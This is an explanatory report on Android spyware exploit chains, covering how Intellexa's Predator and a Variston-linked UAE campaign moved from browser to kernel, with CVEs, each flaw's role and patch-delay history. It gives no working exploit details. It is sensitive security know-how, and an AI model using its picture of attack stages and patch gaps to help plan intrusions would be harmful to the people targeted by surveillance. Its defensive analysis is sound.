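# Commercial spyware exploit chains on Android and the role of their kernel stage

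## What are the stages of an Android spyware attack?

Commercial surveillance vendors sell spyware, exploits or phone-unlocking tools to governments. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to give an attacker access that the software's makers did not intend. On a current Android phone, a single exploit rarely gives enough access to install full spyware, so the vendors run several in sequence, each starting from the access the previous one gained. This sequence, called an exploit chain, usually begins in the browser and often ends in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program on the phone may do.

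*Buying Spying* (2024), a report by Google's Threat Analysis Group, describes a December 2022 campaign against Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates. The targets received links that worked only once. Opening the link loaded a web page that started an exploit chain, which used six flaws to install an implant called BridgeHead. An implant is the spyware that stays on the phone and collects data, and this one could capture the contents of chat and browser apps. The browser then moved on to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and nothing on the screen showed that spyware had been installed.

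The same report divides an infection into delivery, exploitation, installation, data collection and transmission of the data to the operator. The exploit chain runs during the exploitation stage, where it has to get through the barriers that Android and the browser put around each program.

### The barriers, from the web page inwards

*The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) explains that Android makes nearly all of its security decisions at the boundary between processes. A process is a running program with its own memory, and its rights apply to the whole process. An attacker who takes over a process can therefore do everything that process is allowed to do, but needs another flaw to get into the next one.

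Attackers usually first compromise the renderer, a restricted browser process that runs a web page's code. *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*, a document from the open-source Chromium project behind Chrome, describes two layers of confinement (a "sandbox") around the renderer. Android supplies the outer layer. Chrome starts the renderer as an "isolated process", which Android runs under a temporary user ID and a very strict set of SELinux rules. SELinux limits what each Android process may do, even one with root (administrator) rights. Its rules block the renderer's access to the network, the hardware devices, nearly all system services and most of the file system. The inner layer is Chrome's filter on system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. The filter blocks some calls entirely and others only when they carry particular arguments, so the renderer can reach less of the kernel's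 code.

Code in a compromised renderer can still see the page it is displaying, send messages to the rest of the browser and make the system calls that the filter lets through. It cannot switch on the microphone, even if the user has allowed the browser to. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, notes in its source code that an isolated process does not inherit the app's permissions and has to go through one that is not isolated.

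The browser process manages the renderers and holds the rights they lack. A separate GPU process communicates with the graphics hardware. Android sets the SELinux rules, so Chrome cannot add intermediate privilege levels, and according to Chromium the GPU process runs with the same user ID and under the same rules as the browser process. An attacker who gets from the renderer into the GPU process therefore gains the browser's files, network access and permissions, along with direct access to the graphics driver, which is kernel code.

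This gives the attacker only the access of an ordinary app. Each Android app has its own user ID, process and storage, and according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, it cannot read another app's data or dial the phone without permission. A system-call filter also restricts all apps, though it is looser than Chrome's. An attacker who persuades the target to install a fake app starts with this level of access and needs no browser exploit.

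From here the kernel is easier to reach, mostly through its drivers. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* reports that 59% of the kernel flaws apps could reach were exposed through ioctl, a system call that programs use to send commands to drivers. That figure predates the restrictions Android 6 placed on ioctl in response, so it doesn't describe today's phones. But apps still need some access to the graphics driver, since every app draws on the screen.

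The process that runs Android's core services, system_server, has more privileges than an app. Android's original design exempted processes with the system user ID from permission checks, so code running in system_server could do many things that an app needs permission to do. It can also open files that apps can't. Stone (2022), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, analysed an exploit for Samsung phones that ran as an ordinary app and used system_server's rights to open such files. system_server can also reach parts of the kernel that an app can't, which helps an attacker looking for a way into the kernel. However, it does not control kernel memory, and SELinux still applies to it.

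The kernel enforces most of these barriers, including the user IDs, the SELinux rules and the system-call filters. An attacker wants kernel read and write, the ability to read and change kernel memory at chosen addresses. Horn (2020), also of Project Zero, writes that an attacker with sufficient control over the kernel can, among other things, read secrets directly from its memory, access otherwise restricted files, or alter the code of running programs such as a messenger, an email app or system_server.

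Even this has limits. According to the Android Open Source Project's *System and kernel security*, Verified Boot, which checks the system software at every start, prevents an intruder with root rights from permanently changing the operating system. A kernel compromise can get past the lock screen only if the owner has unlocked the phone since its last restart. *From graphics driver to root shell* (Pazukhin, 2026) describes further protections on Samsung phones that an attacker with access to memory must still defeat to gain full control.

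### Labels for exploits are names of roles

Reports on these chains label three stages, which Google Threat Analysis Group defines by their usual order. Remote code execution gets the attacker's code running on the phone, normally inside the browser's renderer. A sandbox escape moves that code into a process with more rights. Local privilege escalation then gives it full rights over the device. Many chains also need an information leak, a flaw that reveals memory addresses the system randomizes to hinder exploits.

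The stage labels describe what an exploit does for the attacker, and the flaw it uses can be in almost any component. *Protecting Android users from 0-Day attacks* (Lecigne and Resell, 2022) documents a chain from October 2021 in which the sandbox escape used a kernel flaw, in a system call (epoll) that the renderer's filter allowed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the yearly review by Google Threat Intelligence Group, which now includes the Threat Analysis Group, describes a flaw in the Android Runtime, the component that runs apps' code. Attackers used it to get from the renderer directly into system_server, so one exploit escaped the sandbox and gained more privileges than ordinary apps have, without a kernel flaw.

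Other escapes in that review reached the GPU process through flaws in the graphics libraries for particular chips, and the chains then exploited a kernel flaw. All the browser sandbox escapes that surfaced in 2025 went through the operating system or the hardware's software, and none relied on a generic flaw in the browser's own sandbox. This suggests that the browser's developers have closed off much of the older route. It also means that a chain may work on phones with one make of graphics chip and fail on others.

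A chain can also exploit kernel code more than once. In the Emirates campaign, a flaw in the kernel driver for Arm's Mali graphics chips gave the attackers the rights of the system user. This let them reach a flaw in the kernel's sound code, which gave them kernel read and write access. Jenkins (2023), who analysed this final stage for Project Zero, found that it also used a second flaw in the Mali driver. In this report, "kernel stage" therefore means the part of a chain that gains control over the kernel, even if earlier parts also exploited kernel code.

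### Zero-days, n-days and the fixes that never arrive

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. An n-day is one they exploit after the fix is available, on devices that have not received it. In the simplest case, the user hasn't installed the update. Between November 2023 and July 2024, for example, attackers planted exploits on Mongolian government websites, including a chain against Chrome on Android. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, reports that patches for all the flaws were available.

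A fix can exist before it reaches the phone, leaving the owner with nothing to install. Android's kernel comes from Linux, and a fix made there ("upstream") has to pass through Android's kernel versions and the phone maker's before it arrives in an update. The Linux developers fixed the epoll flaw in September 2020, over a year before the October 2021 campaign. But as Lecigne and Resell explain, nobody had flagged the change as a security fix, so most Android kernels did not adopt it. Google's Pixel phones ran kernels recent enough to include it, while every Samsung kernel was still vulnerable.

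Phone makers can also be slow to ship driver fixes, which come from a different supplier. In January 2022, Arm fixed the Mali driver flaw that gave the Emirates attackers system rights, but Samsung's latest firmware still lacked the fix that December.

Google's labels for these two flaws are not quite consistent. Lecigne and Resell class the epoll flaw as a zero-day, although the fix was public in Linux. *Buying Spying* counts the Mali flaw among those with patches available, but adds that it functioned as a zero-day on Samsung phones. The labels presumably differ because Arm had announced a vulnerability and Linux had not. The two flaws were equally bad for the owner of a fully updated Samsung phone. A published fix helps attackers because it points to the flaw and saves them the work of discovering one, and Lecigne and Resell say that attackers actively look for flaws whose fixes are slow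 to reach devices.

Zero-days become less useful once someone discovers them. In a 2021 offer that Google Threat Analysis Group reproduces, Intellexa, the vendor of the Predator spyware, asked €8 million for the ability to run implants on ten phones at a time. The price included a one-year guarantee that the company would supply a new exploit if a patch stopped one from working.

### How researchers recover a chain, and why parts go missing

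Most of the public evidence comes from Google's teams, Amnesty International's Security Lab and Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. Their investigations often start from a link. A target who distrusts a message can pass it on to researchers, and Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) notes that operators take this risk with every link they send. In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer from Balochistan, in Pakistan, received a link over WhatsApp from an unknown number. The Security Lab attributed it to Predator based on the link's characteristics and the behaviour of the server behind it.

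Attributing an infection link is much easier than obtaining the exploit. Amnesty International's *The Predator Files* (2023) notes that these links often expire quickly and work only in certain countries, which makes it harder for researchers to capture valuable zero-days. When Google's researchers opened live Predator links posted by an account on X, they reached the installation server but received no exploit.

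Infected phones also hold traces. On iPhones in Egypt and Greece, investigators found processes with the same two names running from a directory that Apple's own processes do not use. Such traces are good evidence that an implant ran, but they don't necessarily show which flaws let it in. Vendors also try to remove them. A leaked Intellexa document from 2020 describes a module that deletes Predator in predefined cases to keep it from forensic investigators.

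Sometimes the files turn up elsewhere. Between July 2024 and February 2025, several suspicious images appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files. Charrier and colleagues report that Google learned of the images through a lead from Meta and that they were exploits for Samsung's image-processing software. In July 2021, someone anonymously sent Google an entire exploitation framework through Chrome's bug-reporting program. One of the framework's scripts contained the name of the Spanish vendor Variston.

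Each of these routes tends to yield only part of a chain. The attackers' server often sends later stages only after earlier ones have succeeded, so a researcher who catches one exploit may not have the stages before or after it. In September 2021 Google recovered a sandbox escape from an attack on an up-to-date Samsung phone, but not the exploit that came before it or the one it then downloaded to raise its privileges. In Stone's case, Google had the exploit library, which contained the kernel end of the chain, but never obtained the app that would have loaded it. The absence of a kernel stage from a published chain is therefore weak evidence that the attackers had none.

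The same gaps affect the totals. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Fifteen of the 90 were in mobile operating systems, up from nine the year before. Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups for the first time since it began tracking.

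The attribution is striking because the vendors have been getting better at hiding. The rise from nine to fifteen is harder to interpret. Several of the chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws each, and researchers recovered more complete chains than in earlier years, when they sometimes found only one flaw from a chain. Part of the increase must therefore come from better recovery, and fifteen flaws may amount to only a handful of chains. The count also excludes n-days by definition. Under Google's classification, it would omit two of the six flaws in the Emirates chain, including the Mali flaw that the attackers used to reach the kernel.

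## Where does the kernel come in Intellexa's Predator chains?

Intellexa's Predator spyware began at Cytrox, a company that started building Android malware in North Macedonia in 2017. Gentile, Malhotra and Ventura of the security group Cisco Talos report that WiSpear, a Wi-Fi interception company, bought Cytrox in 2018, and that the two companies joined Nexa Technologies and Senpai Technologies in the Intellexa alliance in 2019. They also report that the alliance's developers had rebuilt Predator for Android by April 2020 and began an iPhone version the following month.

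The US government sanctioned Intellexa and its founder, Tal Dilian, in 2024. Lega Nerd's *Predator Intellexa* (2026) reports that the Treasury later lifted sanctions on three other executives. It also reports that Predator infected the iPhone of Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido in 2024. Amnesty International tied the attack to Intellexa through the servers involved, but it is not clear which flaw the attackers used. Much of the public record on Predator similarly has good evidence of the vendor but covers only parts of the exploit chain.

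### Several ways to open a link

Predator relies almost entirely on links that the phone's browser has to open. The linked page then loads the first exploit. The best account of how operators arrange this comes from the Intellexa leak, a collection of internal documents, marketing material and training videos. Inside Story, Haaretz and the WAV Research Collective investigated the leak, and Amnesty International checked the technical evidence.

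The leaked material describes three systems that open the link remotely, without a tap from the target:

- Mars needs the help of the target's phone company or internet provider. The operator switches it on and waits until the target visits an unencrypted website, and Mars then slips the infection link into the traffic.
- Jupiter appears to extend Mars to encrypted websites inside the customer's country, provided the customer holds valid certificates for them.
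- Aladdin shows the target a malicious advertisement, and viewing it is enough. It picks out the target by public IP address, which a government can request from domestic phone companies.

Amnesty International believes that working Predator installations supported Aladdin in 2024. Aladdin was still a minority method in late 2025. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025) reprints parts of a Google post from December 2025, in which Google reports that only a few Intellexa customers used malicious advertisements. Most customers still sent one-time links through encrypted messaging apps.

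The three systems only get the phone's browser to load a page from Intellexa's server. The page still has to deliver an exploit for Chrome, followed by whatever the rest of the chain requires. This lets Intellexa advertise Aladdin as a "0-click" product without having an exploit that works outside the browser. Google's *0-days exploited by commercial surveillance vendor in Egypt*, from September 2023, supports this reading because it reports a campaign in which the same Android exploits arrived both through injected traffic and through links sent directly to the target.

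Other systems named in the leak require the operator to be near the target. One of them, Triton, exploits the radio software of Samsung phones. Amnesty International could not establish whether anyone had used it in recent years.

In a 2023 training video, an Intellexa instructor uses TeamViewer, a remote-support program, to connect to a customer's live system and scroll through its logs. The logs include an attempt to infect the phone of someone in Kazakhstan, which went through several stages and then failed. The server had recorded the phone's software versions, which an operator would want because an exploit that works on one version often fails on another. The instructor appears to have had access to at least ten customer systems, so Intellexa's staff could probably see which attempts were failing.

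### The three campaigns of 2021

The most detailed evidence on Predator's Android exploits dates from 2021, when Google detected three campaigns in three months. Lecigne and Resell conclude with high confidence that Cytrox packaged the exploits and sold them to different government-backed customers. Each campaign had only tens of targets, who received emails with one-time links that looked like shortened URLs.

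The August campaign avoided a direct attack on Chrome's defences. When Chrome on a Samsung Galaxy S21 opened the link, the attackers' server answered with a redirect that abused a logic flaw in Chrome, CVE-2021-38000 (its number in the public catalogue of security flaws). Chrome then opened a second page in Samsung's own browser without asking or warning the user. Samsung's browser ran an older version of Chromium, with flaws that the Chromium developers had already fixed, known as n-days. Lecigne and Resell infer that the attackers had no exploit for the current Chrome and used n-days against Samsung's browser. They captured nothing after the redirect, so they could not confirm this or tell whether a kernel exploit followed. They also believe that a broker sold the redirect flaw and that more than one surveillance vendor probably used it.

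In September the attackers targeted the latest version of Chrome on a fully updated Galaxy S10. The sandbox escape that Google recovered used two Chrome flaws. One was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. The other was an information leak in Chrome's memory diagnostics that revealed addresses from more privileged processes.

The escaped code then downloaded another exploit, which Google never obtained, to raise its privileges and install the implant. Many chains use a kernel exploit for this step. This one could have used the same kernel flaw as the October campaign, since the two campaigns shared a landing page and Samsung's kernels were still vulnerable. But that is a guess, and a flaw in a privileged Android service could also have worked.

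A complete chain found in October, again on an up-to-date Samsung phone with the latest Chrome, needed only two flaws. The first, CVE-2021-38003, was in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gave the attackers full control of the renderer. The second, CVE-2021-1048, was the flaw in the kernel's epoll code, and let them move from the renderer into privileged processes.

An attacker could use the epoll flaw both to escape the sandbox and to gain higher privileges, because the renderer can call epoll directly to wait for activity on many files or connections at once. An attacker who corrupts kernel memory from inside the renderer can skip the browser and GPU processes. In September the attackers had needed three separate exploits, for the renderer, the sandbox and privilege escalation.

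Google recovered only one complete Predator chain for Android in 2021. Its first exploit targeted the renderer, and its second and last targeted the kernel. Lecigne and Resell report that the kernel exploit injected code into privileged processes, where the ALIEN loader ran. They don't say whether it first obtained general kernel read and write access, so it's less certain how much control the attackers gained over the kernel.

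### A security fix that introduced the flaw

The epoll flaw still worked in October 2021 partly because the Linux fix had no security label. Horn gives another reason in *CVE-2021-1048*, which is that Android's own patching rules had originally spread the flaw to phones.

Linux developers introduced the flaw in August 2020 while fixing a different memory-corruption flaw in epoll. An automated testing system found it, and the developers corrected it in September. Official Linux versions that were still receiving updates had the flaw for two to three weeks.

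Google publishes a monthly Android Security Bulletin with the fixes that phone makers have to include. In December 2020 it added the August repair to the bulletin, but not the September correction, which had been public for three months. The correction didn't appear in a bulletin until November 2021. A phone maker that installed only the fixes in the bulletins would have introduced the flaw with the August repair and kept it for nearly a year.

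Phone makers that merged the complete Android version of the kernel received both changes, though not always quickly. According to Horn's reading of the firmware, Google's Pixel 4 XL got the fix in March 2021. Horn does not discuss Samsung, but Samsung's kernels were vulnerable in October 2021, which is consistent with the company applying only the fixes listed in the bulletins.

Horn thinks there is a good chance that the attackers searched specifically for memory-corruption fixes that had reached Linux but not Android. Bad Binder, an earlier Android kernel flaw that attackers exploited in 2019, had also stayed unpatched on phones after an unlabelled fix in Linux.

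Horn then checked whether other security fixes had introduced exploitable flaws, by looking for later corrections to the other kernel fixes in the 2020 and 2021 bulletins. He found several, mostly for crashes, deadlocks and slowdowns, and none had clear security implications. Security fixes therefore seem to introduce exploitable flaws only rarely. Fixes released without a security label are probably a bigger problem, and another of Intellexa's kernel flaws has a similar history.

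### Two kernel flaws out of twelve

In December 2025, Google's post *Sanctioned but Still Spying* listed fifteen zero-days that Google had linked to Intellexa. Red Hot Cyber's *Intellexa Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with Spyware* (2025) reproduces the list, including the role of each flaw, and The Hacker News (2025) names the component each one affects. The list includes flaws that Intellexa bought as well as any it discovered itself.

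Fifteen is a large share for one vendor. Google's researchers had documented about 70 zero-days since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. (That total is smaller than the 90 for 2025 alone because the yearly reviews also draw on other organisations' reports.)

Three of the fifteen flaws are in Apple's software. The other twelve concern Chrome or Android:

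| Role in the chain | Flaws | Where they are | In kernel code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 6 | Five in V8, one in Chrome's handling of links to other apps | 0 |
| Sandbox escape | 3 | Two in Chrome's own code, one in its graphics library Skia | 0 |
| Local privilege escalation | 1 | Arm's Mali graphics driver | 1 |
| Sandbox escape and privilege escalation combined | 2 | Linux's epoll code, the Android Runtime | 1 |

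The epoll and Mali flaws are both kernel flaws. A phone's graphics software includes libraries outside the kernel as well as the driver inside it, but NIST's *CVE-2024-4610* (2024), the Mali flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the affected products as Arm's Bifrost and Valhall GPU kernel drivers. The Android Runtime flaw is not a kernel flaw, since it leads into system_server, a process outside the kernel.

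The severity score in NIST's entry is based on the Mali flaw letting attackers read secret data but not change anything. Google, however, lists the flaw as a privilege escalation, and attackers can rarely raise their privileges by reading alone. Arm disclosed only that an unprivileged local user could gain access to memory the driver had already freed, and the score probably reflects that lack of detail.

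The history of the Mali flaw resembles that of the epoll flaw. Arm removed it in a November 2022 driver version but did not give it a CVE number until June 2024. An Arm spokesperson told The Hacker News (*Arm Mali GPU Drivers*, 2024) that the company had fixed what it considered a "weakness", and that an outside researcher had recently supplied information showing it was a vulnerability. For a year and a half, phone makers had an Arm driver update available but no security notice that it fixed an exploitable flaw. Google's table does not tie the flaw to a campaign or give a date for its use.

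Two of the twelve flaws are therefore in kernel code. Including the three Apple entries, one of which is in the iPhone's kernel, brings the count to three of fifteen.

### Why the count understates the kernel

Browser flaws take up more of the list than kernel flaws, but this does not show that the kernel plays a small part in Intellexa's business or that the hard work is in the browser. The twelve entries are individual flaws, and they do not correspond neatly to stages or chains. For example, the August 2021 redirect is labelled remote code execution, although it only opened a page in another browser. Two of the three sandbox escapes are the pair from September 2021, which worked together in a single exploit.

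Three of the twelve flaws gave attackers higher privileges on Android, and two of those three were in the kernel. Attackers used all six remote code execution flaws at the start of a chain, where a kernel flaw would be of little use because they had no code running on the phone yet.

The list also gives more weight to components whose exploits need replacing often. Five of the twelve flaws are in V8, and three of those have CVE numbers from 2023. Intellexa has a custom framework that accepts different V8 exploits, which suggests that it expects to replace them often. A kernel exploit can last longer. The epoll flaw was still exploitable on up-to-date Samsung phones thirteen months after it was fixed, and a vendor that keeps using one kernel exploit adds only one entry to the list, however many chains include it.

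Leaving out n-days distorts the count further, probably more for the kernel than for the browser. Lecigne and Resell note that Cytrox's developers used n-days alongside their zero-days. Kernel fixes can be especially slow to reach phones, and an attacker who can rely on a published kernel flaw has little reason to use a zero-day.

Even the two kernel flaws are on the list partly because nobody labelled their fixes as security fixes at the time. If someone had, Google would presumably have classed the epoll flaw as an n-day, and the Mali flaw too if Intellexa used it after November 2022. The list could then have had no kernel flaws, even though the attackers broke into phones in the same way.

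The stages that researchers did not capture matter even more. In Egypt in 2023, the same attacker had exploit chains for both iPhones and Android phones. Google and Citizen Lab captured the iPhone exploits, which used three flaws, from the Safari browser down to the kernel. Google reports that they obtained only the renderer exploit from the Android chain. It used a V8 flaw that Chrome had patched that month and that Intellexa had probably used earlier as a zero-day. Because the researchers did not capture the rest of the Android chain, the Egyptian campaign added a kernel flaw to the Apple part of the list but none to the Android part.

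In the three campaigns of 2021 and the one in Egypt, Google recovered the privilege-escalation stage of an Android chain only once, and it was a kernel exploit. One case is not much to generalise from, but it is the only one of the four in which anyone outside Intellexa and its customers could examine that stage.

The implant offers some independent evidence. Cisco Talos analysed Android samples of Predator and its loader in 2023 and found that the software was set up to raise its privileges using a method called QUAILEGGS, or another called "kmem" if QUAILEGGS was absent. Talos obtained neither component. It thinks QUAILEGGS probably exploits the epoll flaw, because the effects match, and it infers from the code around kmem that kmem provides read and write access to kernel memory.

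If Talos is right about both, Predator's developers had planned for more than one way of using the kernel. The kmem component might depend on a flaw not on Google's list, or it might be an interface that works with several exploits. Nobody can tell which without the file. The iPhone version also uses the kernel. *Inside Predator's kernel engine* (Avraham, 2026) describes a kernel component that supports the spyware's surveillance functions.

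Researchers know about at least one other Android chain only indirectly. Android's November 2021 update fixed the epoll flaw. Gentile and colleagues say Intellexa had a working replacement chain within six months, citing the delivery of its system to a new customer in Sudan in May 2022. A delivery date is weaker evidence than a captured exploit, though a customer would be unlikely to pay millions of euros for a system that could not infect current phones. None of the fifteen zero-days has a 2022 CVE number. The Mali flaw could have been part of the chain, since Arm did not fix it until November 2022, but the rest of the chain would be missing from the list.

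Intellexa replaces exploits quickly because it does not have to develop them all itself. Gentile and colleagues describe brokers who sell whole or partial chains by subscription and owe the buyer a working substitute if a patch disables one. A vendor with such a subscription can replace a lost kernel exploit and keep the other stages. The implant needs few changes because most of it does not depend on the Android version.

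The exploits may also run more than once per target. In 2021 Predator did not survive a restart on Android, so an operator had to infect the phone again to keep watching. By April 2022 Intellexa offered survival across restarts as an extra. Gentile and colleagues suggest that this could work as it did on the iPhone, where Predator repeated the original exploit from a page stored on the device each time the phone started. If it does, an update that closed a flaw in the chain could also stop the spyware from running again after a restart.

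Some Predator chains for Android may not contain a kernel exploit. Attackers who used the Android Runtime flaw did not need one to reach system_server, and Charrier and colleagues had earlier seen attackers take the same route out of Chrome with n-days. The exploit that Google failed to obtain in September 2021 could have been of that kind. Two is best read as the minimum number of kernel flaws Intellexa used against Android phones, and the list gives no good basis for estimating how many of the company's chains ended in the kernel.

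## How did the Variston-linked chain get from a web page to the kernel?

The December 2022 campaign against Samsung phones in the United Arab Emirates is much better documented publicly than any Predator attack on Android. Google recovered the whole chain, from the first web page to the kernel, along with the BridgeHead implant. Its researchers also published separate analyses of four of the six flaws. Together, these findings show what each exploit needed to run and what it gave the attackers.

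Amnesty International's Security Lab found the campaign and passed its findings to Google, which captured the chain. The lab traced the campaign back to at least 2020 and found more than 1,000 malicious domains behind it, some imitating news sites. It also saw activity in Indonesia, Belarus and Italy, and thought the countries it had identified were probably only a small part of the total. The attackers targeted desktop computers as well as phones, so the Samsung chain was only part of the operation.

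### Whose chain was it?

The targets received their links by SMS. *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms* (Lecigne, 2023) reports that the page behind the links was identical to a landing page in Heliconia, an exploitation framework that Google attributes to the Spanish vendor Variston. Lecigne writes that the campaign's operator may have been a customer or partner of Variston, or otherwise working closely with it.

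*New details on commercial spyware vendor Variston* (Lecigne and Sevens, 2022) describes the exploitation framework that delivered the exploits, a copy of which Google received anonymously in 2021. Its server compared each visitor's browser, country and IP address with rules set by the customer, and redirected anyone who did not match. Customers could also limit how many times the server delivered the exploit and set an expiry date. Visitors who passed the checks received the renderer exploit. The page requested the sandbox escape only after the renderer exploit worked, and then requested a launcher that fetched the implant.

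Both the exploits and the implant in such a framework can be replaced. The 2021 copy attacked Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft Defender on computers, and in March 2023 Google's Threat Analysis Group found Heliconia delivering three zero-days to iPhones in Indonesia. The 2021 copy contained only a dummy implant, and Lecigne and Sevens believe customers may have supplied their own. The matching landing page is therefore good evidence that the attackers used Variston's framework, but weaker evidence of who wrote the exploits, and it does not identify the government that chose the targets.

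Google's account of the implant is also not quite consistent. One passage of *Buying Spying* treats BridgeHead as Variston's own spyware. Another describes Protected AE, a company led by Variston's two founders, which combines Heliconia with spyware it develops itself and sells the package to governments or to a local broker. BridgeHead could have come from either company.

Variston has since closed. A legal notice in Barcelona confirmed its liquidation, according to a TechCrunch report reprinted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware startup Variston shuts down amid Google exposure* (2025). The company reportedly began winding down after Google exposed it in 2022.

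### Six flaws, four of them in kernel code

The attackers gained access in four steps, using one flaw for each. Two information leaks supported the later steps.

| Flaw | Where it is | Class | Starting access | Status in December 2022 | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-4262 | V8, the browser's JavaScript engine | Type confusion | A web page | Zero-day | Control of the renderer |
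| CVE-2022-3038 | Chrome's Network Service | Use-after-free | The renderer | N-day, fixed in Chrome in August 2022 | Code running outside the sandbox |
| CVE-2022-22706 | Arm's Mali graphics driver, in the kernel | Broken access control | A process outside the sandbox | N-day, fixed by Arm in January 2022 | Code running in system_server |
| CVE-2023-0266 | The kernel's sound subsystem | Race condition leading to a use-after-free | system_server | Zero-day | Kernel read and write |
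| CVE-2023-26083 | Arm's Mali graphics driver, in the kernel | Information leak | Any process that can use the driver | Zero-day | Kernel addresses |
| CVE-2023-21492 | Samsung's version of the kernel | Information leak | Not published | Zero-day | Kernel addresses |

(The main text of *Buying Spying* prints the wrong CVE numbers for the two leaks. Its appendix has the right ones.)

Four of the six flaws are in kernel code, compared with only two of the twelve Chrome or Android flaws in Google's 2025 list of Intellexa zero-days. Most of the difference probably comes from how much the researchers recovered, though Variston's developers may also have preferred the kernel more than Intellexa's did.

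### An old browser made the first half easier

The chain relied on a sandbox-escape flaw that Chrome's developers had fixed in version 105, so it did not work against an up-to-date Chrome. In December 2022, however, the latest version of Samsung's browser still used Chromium 102, which lacked the fix. Targets who kept Chrome updated were still at risk because the attackers made sure the link opened in Samsung's browser, according to Google Threat Analysis Group, which doesn't explain how they did this.

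Predator's operators had sent Chrome users to Samsung's browser in August 2021, presumably for the same reason. The choice of browser depends on which exploits the attacker has. In a chain from November 2022, which Lecigne describes in the same post, the attackers redirected people from Samsung's browser to Chrome.

The first exploit used CVE-2022-4262. Groß, of Chrome's V8 security team, explains that V8 sometimes compiles the same JavaScript more than once and relies on getting the same result each time. In some unusual cases the results differed, and V8 then treated one type of object as another, an error called type confusion. Attackers can generally use type confusion to take control of the renderer. The flaw also affected the then-current version of Chrome, which Google fixed on 2 December 2022. Samsung fixed both this flaw and the sandbox escape in its browser at the end of that month.

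Project Zero's analysis at first described CVE-2022-4262 as an n-day, but Jenkins corrected this on 6 October 2023, noting that it was a zero-day when Google discovered the chain. Chrome's fix came out in the same month as the discovery, which may explain the mistake. The correction matters for judging the attackers' resources, because it means they needed an unpatched V8 flaw to start the chain. If the flaw had been an n-day, they could have reached system_server using only flaws that other people had already found and fixed.

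The attackers used a second exploit to escape the renderer's sandbox. *CVE-2022-3038*, MITRE's public catalogue entry for the flaw, describes it as a use-after-free in the Network Service, the part of Chrome that handles internet traffic. Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero had found it in June 2022. Google's account doesn't identify the process the attackers reached, but it must have been one that could open the graphics driver, which their next exploit attacked. SELinux rules prevent the renderer from opening that driver.

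Samsung's browser also lacked Chromium's recent mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Lecigne writes that the attackers would have needed additional flaws if the browser had included these mitigations. He doesn't list the missing ones, but elsewhere in the post he names the V8 Sandbox and MiraclePtr as two browser mitigations that force exploit developers to find more bugs.

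The V8 Sandbox is meant to confine the damage from a V8 flaw to V8's own memory. Groß says it is designed to break the usual route from flaws like CVE-2022-4262 to control of the renderer. MiraclePtr makes use-after-free flaws harder to exploit, and the chain used one to escape the browser's sandbox. With both defenses in place, the attackers might have needed three or four browser flaws instead of two, though nobody has published a test of this chain against them.

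The old browser let the attackers reuse a sandbox escape that no longer worked in Chrome, and it probably saved them from needing one or more extra exploits. To gain both advantages, they only had to get the link to open in that browser.

### The graphics driver and the route to system_server

Once outside the sandbox, the attackers had roughly the same access as an ordinary app. They gained more by exploiting CVE-2022-22706, the flaw in the Mali driver. Arm warned in an advisory, quoted by Beer (2022) of Project Zero, that an unprivileged user could write to memory that should be read-only. In *CVE-2022-22706 / CVE-2021-39793*, Horn traces this to a missing permission check on memory that programs share with the graphics chip.

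An attacker who can write to read-only memory may be able to control what other processes do. To save space, Android keeps a single copy of common code libraries in memory, and many processes run code from that copy without being allowed to change it. Horn gives shared libraries as an example of what the flaw exposed. He did not have the attackers' exploit, and Google has not explained how the attackers got from the driver into system_server, but altering code that system_server also runs would be an obvious way.

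Arm had missed this flaw about ten months earlier, when it fixed a nearly identical one, CVE-2021-28664. The driver contained the same mistake in two places, and Arm corrected only one. Horn thinks an attacker could likely have found the second by studying the first fix and looking for similar code.

Attackers exploited the flaw before Samsung shipped a fix to its customers. Beer mentions an exploit for it that attackers had used against Google's Pixel 6, and Lecigne notes that the flaw was marked as exploited when Arm fixed it. Google shipped the fix for Pixel phones in March 2022, two months after Arm's advisory and at least nine months before Samsung did.

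Arm had published an advisory for this flaw and assigned it a CVE number, and there was evidence that attackers were using it. Phone makers therefore did not have the excuse they had with the epoll flaw and Intellexa's later Mali flaw, that nobody had labelled the fix as a security fix. A clear label is evidently not enough when a phone maker is slow to adopt driver updates.

Slow delivery of fixes remains a problem. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tracked fixes for Linux kernel flaws that an ordinary app could exploit. The fixes that reached the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 during the study took a median of 181 days.

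The Pixel attacks also connect this flaw to Intellexa. Google Threat Analysis Group's appendix lists CVE-2021-39793, Google's number for the same flaw on Pixel phones, among Intellexa's zero-days, along with the Mali flaw that Arm had only partly fixed. Intellexa thus appears to have used the flaw while it was secret, and the attackers in the Emirates used it after the fix was public. Neither Mali flaw is on Google's 2025 list of fifteen Intellexa zero-days, so that list understates how many kernel flaws Intellexa used.

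### Why the attackers needed two flaws in kernel code

Although the Mali driver runs in the kernel, the attackers had to attack the kernel again after exploiting it, because the two flaws differed in who could reach them and what they let an attacker change.

Code with an ordinary app's rights can reach the graphics driver. A flaw in that driver, CVE-2022-22706, let the attackers change memory that belonged to programs, and Google describes the result as system access. They could run code in system_server with the system user's rights, but they could not yet read or change the kernel's own memory.

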